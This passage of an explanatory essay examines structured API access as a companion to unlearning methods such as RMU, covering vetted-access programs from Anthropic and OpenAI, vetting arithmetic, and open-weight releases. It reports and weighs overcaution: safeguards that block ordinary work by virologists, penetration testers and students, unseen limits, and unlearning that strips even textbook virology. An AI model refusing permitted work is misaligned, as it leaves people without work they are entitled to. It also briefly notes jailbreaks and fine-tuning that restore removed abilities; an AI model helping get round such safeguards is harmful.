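If a defense keeps triggering on a virologist's ordinary questions, the developer can give her a model without the defense. Li and colleagues proposed this arrangement, which they call structured API access, when they introduced RMU. Everyday users would get the unlearned model, while approved users, such as virology researchers, security professionals and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), would get the original. An API lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers, so the developer can choose which version answers each account.

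Li and colleagues expected unlearning to hurt defenders as much as attackers where knowledge is dual-use, especially in cybersecurity. They noted that knowing attackers' tactics helps defenders find and remove vulnerabilities. If a customer fine-tunes the public model on hazardous text, a developer that controls the API can apply unlearning again before serving the fine-tuned model.

### What a developer would need

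Hosting two versions of a model needn't be expensive, because RMU leaves most of the weights unchanged and a developer could switch off RR's adapters for approved users.

A bigger difficulty is that the original model also helps a virologist with hacking. To give each group only its own subject, the developer would need four versions: the original, one without biology, one without cybersecurity, and one without either. Adding chemistry, which Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn, would raise the number to eight.

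The developer also has to decide whom to trust. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), recommends rating each tool's risk, setting access tiers to match, and verifying that users at each tier are legitimate. NTI argues that API access with oversight can let more people use a tool responsibly.

Vetting helps because it changes the odds that a question is harmful. Suppose 100,000 people want to ask a dual-use virology question and 200 of them are malicious. Everyone applies for access, and the developer approves 90% of the legitimate applicants and 5% of the malicious ones:

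| | Legitimate | Malicious | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99,800 | 200 | 0.2% |
| Approved | 89,820 | 10 | 0.01% |
| Not approved | 9,980 | 190 | 1.9% |

Suppose the developer considers one misuse as bad as 1,000 false alarms, which gives the earlier cutoff of about 0.1%. It would then block everyone if it had no vetting. Vetting lets nearly 90,000 legitimate users and ten malicious ones get their answers. But the 9,980 legitimate users without approval are left in a group where the share of attackers is over nine times the original, which strengthens the case for blocking them.

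### One model under two names

Anthropic has the closest current equivalent. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had the safeguards lifted in some areas and was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

The arrangement continued in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

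When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

Anthropic also calls this re-routing, but it differs from Representation Rerouting (RR). Separate classifiers detect the request, and the system passes it to another model. The companies' accounts don't indicate that Anthropic, OpenAI or Moonshot uses RMU or RR for the safeguards discussed here. Their programs illustrate the problem of access, but their figures don't measure how often RMU or RR misfires.

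Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out who can get looser cybersecurity safeguards. It has three tiers, and two of them cover writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
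| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations provide a registration number and describe their security work, and the higher tiers require further evidence. Anthropic conducts an in-depth review of applications for the Specialized tier with the US government.

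After approval, Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to check for misuse, and it can withdraw access. Organizations also have to secure their accounts, since a stolen account would give an attacker the same access. Some requests remain blocked in every tier, including requests to destroy data on a mass scale and any request with a stated malicious intent.

The program loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved malware analyst is still subject to the biology ones. This is easier with separate classifiers than with unlearning, because a developer can adjust classifiers for each account without making another version of the model. But Anthropic warns that participants may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

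### OpenAI's programs

OpenAI has also shifted from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that is more permissive for vetted users, and planned to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or testing systems without authorization.

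The biology program is stricter. Only organizations can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and their research purpose must fit their institution's mission. The terms call for channels for reporting misconduct and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organization must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover third parties' claims if someone uses its access in a way that breaks the terms. Organizations must apply separately for access to GPT-Rosalind, which is for frontier life sciences research.

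In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. The program is for select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI.

### The people without an institution

These rules suit large employers best. A freelance penetration tester (someone clients pay to break into their systems) can join Anthropic's Defense tier, but penetration testing belongs to the Red Team tier, which is closed to individuals. Work for clients needs another approval.

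A small testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. Without either, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of client work from the past year. A competent firm that opened six months ago could be rejected just because its registration is too new.

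Students have a different problem because applications ask them to describe work they are still learning to do. Anthropic's program is closed to free accounts. A student with a paid account can apply as an individual, but may have no security work to show. OpenAI's biology terms allow scientific education under an institution's supervision, so a student at an approved university might have access when someone learning alone would not.

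Access can also depend on location. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced Mythos 5.1 only for a set of US organizations, with plans to add international partners, so even a qualified virologist in Kenya would have had to wait.

Finished products can serve some of these experts without giving them unrestricted access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the use of Mythos 5 in Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests patches. Anthropic also lets approved firms apply to build defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. These products can help a small company fix its code, but not a researcher who needs to ask the model an unusual question.

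### What blocked users lose

At Fable 5's launch, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. That average hardly applied to biologists, because Anthropic had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

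By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic counts those requests as dual-use, so its false-positive figures would not include a blocked vaccine developer.

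Proving their identity didn't necessarily help experts. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered a plan to verified heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories, but those in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models. A separate program for Mythos had only just enrolled its first life scientists.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards interrupted users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's had. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and vulnerability scans of compiled programs still went to Opus. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* warns that malware analysis may also be interrupted, although much of that work is defensive.

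Benchmark scores give a rough idea of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model, so any gap beyond chance comes from the safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, the gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 was only 0.7 points. Neither test separately measures the work of virologists or security staff, for whom the loss could be much larger.

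Users also complained about limits they couldn't see. Fortune (2026) reported that these applied to the development of advanced language models, not to biology or security, and that Anthropic estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company later made the limits visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". A user who doesn't know about a block has no reason to apply for access, and the same would be true of someone who got a fluent wrong answer from an RMU model.

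Neither company seems to publish how many applicants it rejects or how much approved work its safeguards still block. Those figures would show whether vetting gets the blocked answers to the people who need them.

### Why downloadable weights get one setting

Structured access works only if the developer runs the model. Once anyone can download the weights, people can use the model without an account, so the developer can't check identities, monitor use or withdraw access. Giving the original weights only to vetted experts wouldn't solve this, because a single leaked copy could spread to everyone else.

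A developer could publish a restricted model and offer the original to vetted users through an API. That would help some experts, but not a security team barred from sending a client's files to an outside company. The team could fine-tune the public model to restore what it needs, as Shilov and colleagues did with RMU, but an attacker could do the same.

The Chinese company Moonshot recently faced this choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the company had reduced the model's offensive abilities amid fears that more autonomous AI could accelerate hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model's score on a hacking test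 fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still improved on its predecessor by 48 points, compared with 57.5 without the removal, so attackers still got a far more capable tool. Everyone who downloads the model gets the same reduced ability, including penetration testers, who use many of the same skills as attackers but with permission.

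The effect on other defensive work, such as writing patches or analyzing malware, is unclear because no one seems to have published scores for models with and without the removed material. The loss might be small if the model can still use information that a defender supplies, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could in biology, but attackers could supply the same information.

### Who should bear the cost?

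Arguably, blocking shared knowledge hurts defenders more than attackers, though Li and colleagues claimed only that it may hurt them equally. Defenders tend to follow the rules and may have to wait weeks for approval, while attackers can try jailbreaks, stolen accounts or another company's model. An attacker also needs only one serious flaw in a system, but a defender has to find them all.

Anthropic makes the opposite case for biology. Its assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere, and it argues that misuse could be catastrophic. Skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and legitimate research can involve dangerous material. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. It may therefore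 be hard to tell a request's purpose from the request alone.

Anthropic also points out that the alternative to broad blocking was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months, which would have left everyone, including biologists, without it. With the fallback, biologists could at least still get help from an older model.

The argument for giving defenders access is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Finding a software flaw is often the first step toward fixing it, and a patch can protect every user. Knowing how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't immediately provide a vaccine, and nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. The companies' rules broadly follow this difference. Anthropic opened vulnerability searches to all Fable users while keeping virology blocked. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals for cybersecurity but accepts only organizations for biology.

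Even in biology, the case for accepting losses depends on the model offering dangerous help that people can't easily get elsewhere. That case doesn't justify blocking introductory virology, which RMU almost entirely removed from Zephyr even though any student can find it in a textbook.
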